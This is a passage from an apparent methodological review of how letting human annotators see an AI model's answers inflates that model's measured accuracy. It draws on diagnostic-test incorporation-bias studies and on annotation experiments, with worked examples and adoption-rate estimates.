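Menten and Lesaffre (2015) found a similar pattern in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, which simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect standard. The bias in the difference between the tests' sensitivities or specificities could be fairly small. It became strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. Showing raters one model's answers and then using their labels to compare that model with an outside rival creates the same situation.

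Menten and Lesaffre also found that comparisons based on odds ratios were more biased, even when all the errors were independent. In the worked example, the rival's true diagnostic odds ratio is 1.7 times the first model's, but blind labels reduce this to 1.4 times. A difference in accuracy is therefore a safer basis for comparing models, though copying can still reverse that difference.

Assuming that the rival's errors are independent of the first model's is usually too pessimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

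A rival that shares the first model's mistakes also benefits from some of the copying. If half of the rival's mistakes fall on items the first model also gets wrong, the two models disagree on 20% of items and the ranking flips when λ is about 0.14. If all of the rival's mistakes fall on such items, the models disagree on only 4% of items and the rival keeps its lead until λ is about 0.44. This fits the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues, in which a key based on one parser's output also raised the other parser's score, though by less.

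The extreme case is a λ of 1, where every label is the model's own answer. Some developers create this case deliberately by using one AI model's answers as the answer key for scoring others. Kim and colleagues found that this practice overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, which lost marks whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

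Goel and colleagues report a real case in which a judge scored the weaker model higher. They had Qwen2.5-72B decide, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. It accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. No person copied anything here, and the judge may have favoured its own family's style as well as its mistakes. But across all nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

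### When adoption is uneven

Real raters copy selectively. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected most of the good advice.

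When raters adopt correct and incorrect answers at different rates, the inflation is the total number of answers adopted, and the estimator gives an average of the two rates across the disagreements. The labels are more accurate than under uniform copying. Raters who are right 90% of the time and adopt advice at Berger and colleagues' rates would improve their labels with any model that is right more than about 84% of the time, compared with more than 90% under uniform copying.

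How advice is presented may change how often people follow it without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The experimental conditions changed how often they followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. If that is typical, a single λ can reasonably describe the difference between two labelling interfaces, though it leaves out people's modest ability to spot bad advice.

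Difficulty causes a larger problem, because raters copy more on hard items, where they and models disagree most and copying therefore distorts the labels most. In all three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people relied more on an algorithm's advice when questions were hard. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* likewise found that people gave advice more weight in difficult tasks, where they also felt less confident in their own first estimates.

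Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. The model is right on 95% of the easy items and the raters on 98%. On the hard items, the model is right 65% of the time and the raters 82%. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%, but blind agreement is 76.4%, slightly higher than before, because the model and the raters both make most of their mistakes on hard items. With λ at 0.3 on all items, exposed agreement is 83.5%. If λ is instead 0.1 on easy items and 0.5 on hard ones, the average adoption rate is the same, but exposed agreement rises to 86.8%.

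The estimator gives 0.44 in the second case, although the average adoption rate is 0.3. It gives more weight to hard items because they supply most of the disagreements. The 0.44 figure is more useful for predicting how much a score is inflated. But it applies only to data with a similar mix of difficulty, so an adoption rate measured on easy items would underestimate the inflation on a hard benchmark.

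Raters may also adopt "yes" answers more readily than "no" answers, or the reverse. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an AI wrongly marked eight normal chest X-rays as abnormal. Radiologists gave false positives on these images 51.4% of the time without the AI and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time with it, depending on the experimental condition. From these numbers, the estimator gives an adoption rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, though eight images are too few for a precise figure.

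The effect can also differ between groups of readers. According to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised the accuracy of readers as a whole on images with and without disease, but it lowered students' accuracy on images with disease by 3.4 points.

A single agreement rate can hide such differences. In the first example, suppose raters adopt half of the "yes" answers they would otherwise have rejected, but only a tenth of the "no" answers. Overall agreement is 81.8%, the same as with a uniform λ of 0.3. But measured specificity is 85.5% and measured sensitivity is 78.8%, while the true value of both is 80%. The model's false alarm rate looks lower than it is because raters have accepted many false alarms as correct.

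### When one answer is rare

The examples so far have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, but many real tasks do not. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 messages are actually abusive, and the accuracies are still 80% for the model and 90% for the raters. Blind raters correctly label 90 of the abusive messages and mislabel 90 of the 900 harmless ones as abusive. The model flags 72 of those 90 abusive messages and 18 of those 90 harmless ones. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 90 out of 180, or 50%, when the true figure is 80%. Its measured specificity is about 79%, close to the true 80%.

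Copying then affects the two measures differently. With λ at 0.5, measured sensitivity is 79.5%, close to the true value, while measured specificity is 89%, nine points too high. No single adoption rate cancels both biases. Overall agreement is 74% with blind labels and 87% with exposed ones, the same as in the balanced example, so it can't be used to detect this difference.

*Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated 10,000 medical studies in which the disease ranged from rare to common. With a perfect reference standard, a test's measured accuracy did not depend on how common the disease was. With an imperfect one, measured sensitivity rose and measured specificity fell as the disease became more common, although the test had not changed. An inflation figure from one dataset may therefore not apply to another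 with a different share of "yes" items, even if raters copy equally often in both.

### When the model and the raters already share mistakes

The model and blind raters may make many of the same mistakes without any copying, for instance because the same wording misleads both. Kohn and colleagues give a medical example from a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a true sensitivity of 37%. The usual standard, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, detected only 8. The genetic test was positive for 5 of those 8, so its sensitivity against that standard seemed to be 62.5%, which was too high because both methods tended to miss the same patients.

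*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. It compares a test with 80% sensitivity against a standard that finds only half of the true cases. If the two err independently, the measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results have a moderate correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, the measured sensitivity is 96%.

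In the first worked example, the model errs on 200 of 1,000 items and the raters err on 100. Because their errors are independent, both err on 20 of the same items. Suppose instead that both err on 70, the amount of overlap in the correlated case that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated. Blind agreement is then 84%, four points above the model's true accuracy of 80%. If raters then copy with λ at 0.3, agreement rises to 88.8%. Copying adds 4.8 points here, compared with 7.8 when errors were independent, because there are fewer disagreements to remove. The total overstatement is still larger, at 8.8 points instead of 1.8.

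Shared mistakes can also look like copying. A developer without blind labels might calculate that independent errors should give 74% agreement, observe 84%, and conclude that λ was 0.38, although nobody had copied anything. Blind labels on a sample of the items prevent this misreading, because the estimator uses the measured A0 and doesn't assume that errors are independent. Comparing blind labels with exposed ones measures how much agreement exposure added, but it can't detect that the blind figure of 84% is itself four points too high.

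## What studies of medical tests have measured

Medical researchers have estimated how much inflation contaminated standards cause in practice by comparing published studies of the same test, some with a contaminated standard and some without. The copying model gives the inflation only for an assumed adoption rate.

### How to measure the effect of a design fault

Researchers start with meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one test. Within each meta-analysis, they separate the studies that have a particular fault from those that don't. They divide the first group's diagnostic odds ratio by the second's to get the *relative diagnostic odds ratio*. Suppose the average diagnostic odds ratio for a blood test is 30 in studies where the diagnosing doctors could not see the test result, and 39 in studies where they could. The relative ratio is 39 / 30, or 1.3. A value above 1 means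 the faulty studies report higher accuracy. The researchers then average the relative ratios across many tests.

Researchers compare studies of the same test because accuracy varies enormously between tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, used 31 meta-analyses whose pooled diagnostic odds ratios ranged from 1.2 to 565. Faults in studies also tend to occur together, so the researchers used a regression that estimates the effect of each fault while holding the others constant. *Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews* applied the method to obstetrics and gynaecology, and its regression also adjusts for the threshold at which each study called a result positive.

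Nobody assigns these faults to studies at random. Part of any difference may therefore come from patients or methods that the regression leaves out.

### Two large comparisons

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) analysed 184 studies containing 218 test evaluations. Rutjes and colleagues analysed 487 studies and left out every meta-analysis the earlier team used, so the two sets of results are independent. The table gives the relative diagnostic odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

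| Fault | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The index test forms part of the reference standard | not measured | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8) |
| Readers knew the other test's result | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Different patients received different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |

Incorporation raises the diagnostic odds ratio by an estimated 40%, but the interval includes both a 30% reduction and almost a threefold increase. The later study's intervals are wider, even though it had more data, because Rutjes and colleagues allowed for a fault affecting some tests more than others.

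The 1999 figure for unblinded reading is the closer match to an exposed label, because it concerns people who applied the reference standard while knowing the index test's result. Rutjes and colleagues grouped together all studies without full blinding, including those in which only the person reading the index test knew the reference standard's result.

A study has the third fault if, for example, patients with a positive scan have surgery, which shows whether they have the disease, and the others have only a follow-up visit. Rutjes and colleagues explain that apparent accuracy rises if the second standard tends to make the same mistakes as the test being evaluated. A labelling project would have a similar design if experts checked the messages that a model flagged and crowdworkers checked the rest.

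Other faults can matter more than contamination. Lijmer and colleagues found a relative ratio of 3.0 for studies that recruited sick patients and a control group separately. Obvious cases are easier to detect than the doubtful ones doctors see in practice.

Reviews of the wider literature add little about incorporation. In *Updating QUADAS*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues gathered 101 studies of bias and variation in test evaluations, published between 1963 and 2010. Only two examined incorporation. One found no association with accuracy. This was probably the 2006 analysis, whose ratio of 1.4 was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the effect is absent. The other found higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Results were also mixed on the effect of knowing the index test's result when applying the reference standard. One study found no effect, one found higher sensitivity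 and one found higher overall accuracy.

The published version of the review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), lists the faults for which there is consistent evidence of an effect, including recruiting patients and controls separately and using different standards for different patients. The list does not include incorporation bias or review bias.

### Why the average is so uncertain

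Only 24 of the 487 studies in the 2006 analysis were counted as having incorporation, and they were spread over eight meta-analyses. Some of the 24 may not have had the fault, because Rutjes and colleagues counted studies that didn't report a feature as potentially flawed if they made up no more than a tenth of all studies. Any sound studies in the faulty group would pull the ratio towards 1. The estimated effect of incorporation hardly varied between meta-analyses, but eight are too few to establish that it is the same for every test. The researchers warn that an unclear average effect is not a reason to ignore a fault in a particular study.

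Blinding is hard to assess because many studies don't report it. In the same analysis, 216 studies did not report who knew which results, and only 84 were clearly blinded in both directions. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker used to detect infection in newborns, found information about blinding in only 2 of 18 reports. In 10 of the 18, the reference standard included the older test that researchers were comparing with procalcitonin. This favours the older test, just as exposed labels favour the model whose answers the raters saw.

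The diagnostic odds ratio can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If a contaminated standard moved the measured sensitivity to 90% and the measured specificity to 64%, the ratio would still be 16, and the relative ratio would be 1. One of the two reviews of incorporation found that sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such shifts.

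### A simulation of a test inside its own standard

Published studies rarely include the true diagnosis of every patient. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) used simulated patients, whose true diagnoses were known. It modelled Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a brain disease for which the definitive test is an autopsy. Doctors diagnose living patients by a composite standard that requires rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests. One of those tests looks for a protein called 14-3-3 in the spinal fluid. A study that judges the 14-3-3 test against this standard therefore has incorporation bias.

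The team simulated 378 scenarios with 5,000 patients in each. In the scenario they considered most realistic, 10% of patients had the disease, and the 14-3-3 test had a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 70%. Both figures were about five points too high when measured against the composite standard. The test wrongly flagged 1,350 of the 4,500 patients without the disease. The composite standard also misclassified about 400 of those 1,350 as having the disease, so their false alarms counted as correct detections.

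If both measures rose by exactly five points, the diagnostic odds ratio would go from 21 to 57, a 2.7-fold increase. If sensitivity rose by only three points, the increase would be 1.9-fold, because small changes in sensitivity greatly affect the ratio when sensitivity is near 100%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.4 from published studies, because the simulation measured inflation against the truth, while the published studies without incorporation had imperfect standards.

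Across the scenarios, measured specificity was up to 20 percentage points too high. Measured sensitivity ranged from 26 points too low to 24 points too high, and was too high in more than three quarters of scenarios. It tended to be too low when the 14-3-3 test had a true specificity of 90%, because the composite standard then diagnosed the disease in some healthy patients whom the test being evaluated had correctly cleared. These patients were counted as cases the test had missed. A test can therefore look worse than it is even when it is part of the standard used to judge it, if that standard makes enough other mistakes.

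Karch and colleagues generated the composite diagnosis and the 14-3-3 result together, with a correlation of 0.8 based on German patient records, instead of building the diagnosis from its separate criteria. The simulation therefore shows the effect of closely shared errors, whatever their cause, and doesn't cover tests that contribute less to the diagnosis.

Relying only on autopsies caused a different problem. The researchers assumed that an autopsy was more likely when the 14-3-3 test and the composite standard disagreed. As a result, 54% of the test's false positives had an autopsy, compared with 21% of its true negatives, and measured specificity was more than 20 points too low. An accurate standard can give a misleading result if the test's results affect which cases are included. The same could happen if a developer scored a model only on items that experts had rechecked because an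 annotator disagreed with the model.

### From medical ratios to human labels

None of these studies measured an adoption rate, but the copying model can convert a relative ratio into one. In the first worked example, blind labels give a measured sensitivity and specificity of 74% each. Because the two are equal, the diagnostic odds ratio is the square of the odds of agreement. A relative ratio of R therefore multiplies those odds by √R. With blind agreement A0, the equivalent adoption rate is:

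λ = 1 − 1 / (1 − A0 + A0√R)

| Relative ratio | Where it comes from | Equivalent adoption rate | Measured accuracy (74% with blind labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Incomplete blinding, 2006 | 0.03 | 74.9% |
| 1.3 | Unblinded reference standard, 1999 | 0.09 | 76.4% |
| 1.4 | Incorporation, 2006 | 0.12 | 77.1% |
| 2.8 | Upper limit for incorporation, 2006 | 0.33 | 82.6% |

The conversion depends only slightly on the rate of blind agreement. A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to an adoption rate of 0.10 if blind agreement is 60%, and 0.15 if it is 95%. An adoption rate of 0.12 adds only about three points to the model's score in the example, but that would still put it ahead of the better rival, which it overtook at about 0.10.

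The effect is probably larger when people read a model's answers. The medical averages probably include many reference standards that leave little room for influence, since a doctor who has seen a test result cannot change what grows in a laboratory culture. Pavlou and colleagues note that knowing the reference standard's result distorts the reading of an index test more when that reading is subjective. Knowing the index test's result should likewise distort a reference standard more when the standard is subjective, and judgements of whether an answer is helpful or a message is abusive often are.

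A medical test result is also usually one finding among many. A cardiologist has to weigh a raised troponin level against the patient's symptoms and ECG. But a chatbot's answer could be used as the label as it stands, and it often comes with a fluent explanation, so a rater can accept it without working anything out.

Other differences suggest that contamination may be weaker in human feedback than in medical diagnosis. When a written definition includes the index test, a positive result counts towards the diagnosis whatever the doctor thinks of it, but a rater can ignore a model. Doctors also have reason to trust an established test, while some annotators distrust AI or have instructions to look for its mistakes.

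The experiments on AI advice that Berger and colleagues combined suggest a ratio above the medical average. In the worked example, the relative ratio would be about 1.8 if adoption were uniform at the 20% rate they found for wrong advice, and about 2.9 at the 34% rate they found for correct advice. Participants had formed a view before they saw the advice, which raters often haven't done when they see a model's answer. The medical ratios support the expectation that contamination usually inflates accuracy, but they are too uncertain, and come from too different a setting, to serve as a correction for human labels.

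### When the fault undermines a whole literature

Even if the average effect of contamination is modest, it can leave a field without a usable estimate of a test's accuracy. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine sort stroke patients into syndromes, partly by the appearance of the tongue, and choose treatments accordingly. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how well tongue signs identify these syndromes. The search produced 13,895 records, but only ten studies, with 3,437 participants, met the inclusion criteria.

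One group of signs, which includes a pale or swollen tongue, had a pooled specificity of 97%, and patients with the syndrome were 31 times as likely to show these signs as patients without it. But the official criteria for the syndromes included the tongue signs under study, or did not clearly exclude them, so incorporation bias may have affected the results.

Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all eight groups of signs. They lowered the rating two levels for risk of bias, mainly because the standard might not have been independent of the tongue signs. They also lowered it because results conflicted, estimates were imprecise and every study came from mainland China, so the evidence would have been weak even with an independent standard. More studies of the same kind could make the estimates more precise, but they would have the same circular standard.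 Huang and colleagues conclude that no statistical adjustment can restore the missing independence. They treat the figures as agreement with the existing way of classifying patients and don't claim that they measure accuracy.

Four of the ten studies used AI to analyse images of the tongue. One model sorted patients into eight syndromes with 97% accuracy, although altered copies of a patient's image may have appeared in both the training and test data. Huang and colleagues warn that such models may inherit the circularity of their labels, because when the diagnoses depend on the tongue, a model can score well by learning the doctors' rules about tongues. They rated the reference standard as low risk in three of the four AI studies, which is hard to reconcile with that warning.

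## Experiments that show the model's labels to some annotators and not to others

Researchers can measure an adoption rate directly by showing a model's labels to some annotators and having others label the same items without them. Most such experiments use tasks that require interpretation. The two with the clearest figures found much more influence than the medical ratios suggest.

### Crowdworkers who labelled themes

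The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines held in New York in 2022. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, and five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt with themes from it. A theme counted as present if at least three of the five chose it.

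One group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list under the excerpt, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or highlighted options in the labelling form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. They also repeated it on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, again with a control group.

The crowd annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the labels were displayed. All five annotators chose GPT-4's label 38% of the time when it was already highlighted, compared with 8% without suggestions.

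The suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Annotators in New York spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the task better, but their results on comprehension checks did not change significantly. The checks used labels on which almost everyone agreed, so they could detect only a serious misunderstanding.

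### What happened to the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that are also in the answer key. *Recall* is the share of the key's labels that the model found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 suits rare themes better than plain agreement does. If a theme occurs in 4 of 200 excerpts, a model that never uses it agrees with the key 98% of the time but has a recall of zero.

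One theme, "Basing decisions on data", covered speakers who mentioned research or evidence when explaining their choice about vaccination. The crowd found it in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. The reported F1 scores imply that GPT-4 had applied it to 18 excerpts. (An appendix lists 12, but that appears to be Llama's count.)

| | Blind labels | Exposed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts where the crowd found the theme | 4 | 19 |
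| Excerpts where GPT-4 and the crowd both found it | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4's precision | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4's recall | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-4's F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both columns. The difference between the blind and exposed labels would also mislead someone who wanted to know why people got vaccinated. Among the three personal motives on the list, considering the data was the rarest in the blind labels but tied for second in the exposed ones.

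Llama's average F1 across all 20 themes rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions, much like GPT-4's rise from 0.47 to 0.79. The increase varied widely by theme. For trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 whether or not annotators saw the suggestions, perhaps because there was little disagreement to remove. But the score for unmet community needs rose only from 0.45 to 0.55 despite low initial agreement, so annotators seem to have resisted GPT-4's suggestions more on some themes than on others.

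### Why suggestions from a different model are not neutral

A developer might try to avoid contamination by showing annotators suggestions from a model other than the one being tested. The New York data suggest that this would only partly work. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama's average F1 was 0.62, well above either model's score against the blind crowd's labels.

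If annotators copied all of GPT-4's labels, Llama would therefore score 0.62 instead of 0.44, although nobody had seen Llama's answers. Partial copying would presumably raise its score by less. The same happened with Berzak and colleagues' parsers. Suggestions from a third model would also favour whichever tested model resembled it most.

The two models may agree because they share mistakes or because both are right where the crowd was careless, and their agreement doesn't show which. If both are right, showing annotators GPT-4's labels would move Llama's score closer to the truth. Crowdworkers in a preliminary exercise had only low to medium agreement on most themes, and inconsistent labels lower any model's score against the crowd. The excerpts may also have been ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between experts dropped from 93%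 to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with one another.

### Experts and repeated experiments

A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In an earlier paper, *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues asked experts to assign topics to documents about AI policy. The experts agreed with the model 43.9% of the time without its suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them. In another stage, the experts drew up the list of topics, and Schroeder and colleagues note that those who had seen the model's list produced different lists from those who had not.

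In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people label social media comments about housing costs in two rounds, first alone and then by correcting a language model's labels. Annotators agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, so a difference in the comments between rounds is a less likely explanation for the change. Practice could still explain part of it, because the annotators always labeled alone first.

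### Adoption rates from the experiments

None of these studies reports an adoption rate, but the copying model's formula, (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0), estimates it from the blind agreement (A0) and exposed agreement (A1) they report.

| Experiment | Blind agreement with the model | Exposed agreement | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, at least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |
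| Schroeder and colleagues, at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Schroeder and colleagues, all 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 0.22–0.33 |
| Choi and colleagues, experts | 43.9% | 71.5% | 0.49 |

The first three rows describe the same annotators, so a crowd's adoption rate is not the same as its members' rate. Suppose each of five annotators, working alone, would independently choose a suggested label 45% of the time. A majority would then choose it 41% of the time. If each annotator adopts half of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected, the individual figure rises to 72.5% and the majority figure to 87%. The crowd's estimated adoption rate is then 0.78, even though each member's rate is 0.5.

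Majority voting usually removes individual mistakes, but in this example it strengthens a shared influence. It may also explain why the crowd's rate looks higher than that of Choi and colleagues' experts. The New York figures for the three thresholds are compatible with an average individual rate from about 0.24 to 0.68. If the answer key comes from a majority vote of three out of five, the rate of 0.7 to 0.8 is the relevant one for predicting how much a benchmark score is inflated.

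The New York estimate covers only the labels GPT-4 suggested, so it doesn't show how often annotators left out a theme because GPT-4 had not suggested it. Both estimates assume that the people and items in the two conditions were comparable, and that seeing a suggestion never made anyone less likely to choose it. If some annotators reacted against the model, λ measures the net effect and understates how many labels changed.

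Even the lower estimate of about 0.5 is large. In the earlier worked example, an adoption rate of 0.10 was enough for the worse of two models to rank above the better one.

### Students who corrected the model

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reached a more favourable conclusion. Social science students read German tweets and decided whether each mentioned government measures against Covid-19 and, if so, whether it supported them, opposed them or took no side. Seven students saw no suggested labels, seven saw labels from a fixed model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw labels from a model that started the same but adapted to each student's answers in the second round.

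The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't become more trusting over time. They changed 99 labels from "comment" to "unrelated" and 88 from "comment" to "support" or "refute", and they rejected 101 suggestions of "support". One student in the third group accepted nearly every label in less than a second each, and the researchers removed that student's work.

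These corrections show that most students were reading the tweets, but we can't tell how many of the model's mistakes they missed, because the new tweets had no expert labels. The shares of each label suggest that the model had some influence. Students without suggestions called 40.1% of the new tweets unrelated and 34.6% neutral comments. For students who saw the fixed model's suggestions, the shares were 32.7% and 41.5%. Judging by the corrections, the model's most frequent mistake was to label unrelated tweets as comments, and students missing some of these mistakes would shift the shares in this direction.

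But the difference is also toward the experts' labels. The experts had called 26.5% of the tweets they labeled unrelated and 44.5% comments, so the students may have learned from the suggestions to use the categories as the experts did.

A smaller study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, also found a limited effect. Eighteen people marked when events in videos began and ended, and labelled the events as normal or abnormal. When they started from an AI model's labels, they took 23% less time and were more consistent with one another. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without the model, and the researchers saw no large shift away from that consensus. The annotators may still have shifted towards the model, because keeping more of its start and end times could make them more consistent with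 one another without bringing them closer to the consensus.

### Experts and questions with a checkable answer

Suggestions seem to have much less influence when experts look up facts. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details such as tumour grade from 893 hospital pathology reports. Two pathologists corrected the model's drafts to make the answer key, and a third settled their disagreements. To check for bias, the two pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without seeing a draft.

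The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare the two methods. Kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They calculated the change in kappa for each of 93 combinations of annotator, organ and type of information. The average change was 0.015 and the median was zero. Kappa was higher with the drafts in 14 combinations, lower in 7 and the same in 72. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically influence the pathologists.

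This is the best evidence so far that experts can resist suggestions, but it isn't conclusive. The same two people labelled the reports with and without the model's labels, so their memory of earlier answers could have hidden a difference. Any difference was also likely to be small. The model's answers matched the final key 92% of the time, and if they matched the blind labels as often, even an adoption rate of 0.5 would raise agreement by only four points. The researchers made that key from corrected drafts and used the blind labels only for the bias check.

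The contrast with Choi and colleagues' experts suggests that the task matters at least as much as expertise. A pathologist can find the tumour grade in the report, whereas several topics may fit a policy document equally well. No experiment here tested the same experts on both kinds of task, so the effects of task and expertise are hard to separate.

Even when a question has one correct answer, a model's label can influence annotators who can't check that answer. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, told participants that they came from AI, and included several kinds of error.

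| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing numbers. To catch the third, they had to understand and apply the rules, and they missed more than two thirds of these errors even though the rules stayed at the bottom of every screen. They also did badly when a correct figure looked wrong. In one table, participants had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity to tell that the suggestion was right, and 21% accepted it.

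Every participant saw suggestions, so these results can't give an adoption rate, because some people who accepted a wrong figure would have made the same mistake alone. The study does show that the influence of suggestions varied with annotators' attitudes to AI. Among those surveyed about these attitudes a week before the task, the more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

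### Whether suggestions mislead annotators or teach them

A model's suggestions can make labels more accurate. In *Large Language Model (LLM)-Predicted and LLM-Assisted Calculation of the Spinal Instability Neoplastic Score*, clinicians rated how unstable cancer had made patients' spines. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference standard, they scored 0.968 alone and 0.993 with a language model's help. The model scored 0.990, so a clinician who copied its ratings would have done almost as well.

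In the German tweet study, students labelled 60 control tweets that experts had already labelled. Students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, those with the fixed model 91%, and those with the adapting model 83%. This seems to be stronger evidence of teaching, but the fixed model's suggestions were right on 97% of these tweets because its training data and the control tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets. On tweets kept out of its training, it was right only about 68% of the time.

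Copying alone could therefore explain the improvement. Because the suggestions were almost always right on the control tweets, the students' accuracy there is close to their agreement with the model, which gives an adoption rate of roughly 0.7. If the students had copied at the same rate on new tweets, they would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than students working alone. They corrected many suggestions on the new tweets, so they may have done better than that, but the control tweets had too few wrong suggestions to show much about how students handled the model's mistakes.

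Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels for the new tweets, then tested them on the experts' labels. The models trained on labels from students who saw suggestions did better than the one trained on labels from students who saw none. The researchers conclude that the suggestions passed on knowledge from the experts. This is a reasonable reading and a good argument for using such labels in training, but the benefit depended on a model that had learned from experts in that exact task.

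GPT-4 had no such training in the New York experiment. It received the themes and instructions but no examples labelled by the community workers who wrote the themes, so it may have used some themes in a sense the workers did not intend. Or the blind crowd may have overlooked themes that were present, which is easy to do with a list of 20. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, the original annotators were usually right when they applied a label but often missed about half the cases where it belonged. A language model found some of the missed cases, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

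Those figures probably exaggerate how much people miss in general, because the items an expert rechecked focused on disagreements with the model. The project also hid the model's labels until annotators had made a first judgement, citing the experiments by Choi and Schroeder and their colleagues.

The results for the theme about data are weak evidence that annotators did more than copy GPT-4's labels. The exposed crowd found the theme in four excerpts where GPT-4 had not, and the blind crowd found it in none. Four excerpts could be chance, but annotators may have picked up a broader sense of the theme from GPT-4's suggestions and applied it themselves. Comparing both sets of labels with the community workers' judgements would show which sense was closer to what the workers meant.

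Researchers could also remove the suggestions after a while and have experts check the annotators' later labels. People who had learned the task should stay more accurate, people who had only been copying should return to their earlier accuracy, and people who had learned the model's mistakes should keep making them. Neither the German nor the New York experiment included such a stage. If annotators learn a model's habits, a developer who wants blind labels will need people who have never seen the model's suggestions, even on earlier items.

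## Experiments on when and how much of the model's judgement raters see

An annotator can see a model's answer before starting work, or only after recording an answer of their own. Software can show part of the model's work, such as the web pages it found, without its verdict. Researchers have varied both the timing and the amount shown, mostly to learn how AI can help people make better decisions, but their results also show which arrangements lead people to copy the model more.

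### Radiologists who gave a diagnosis first

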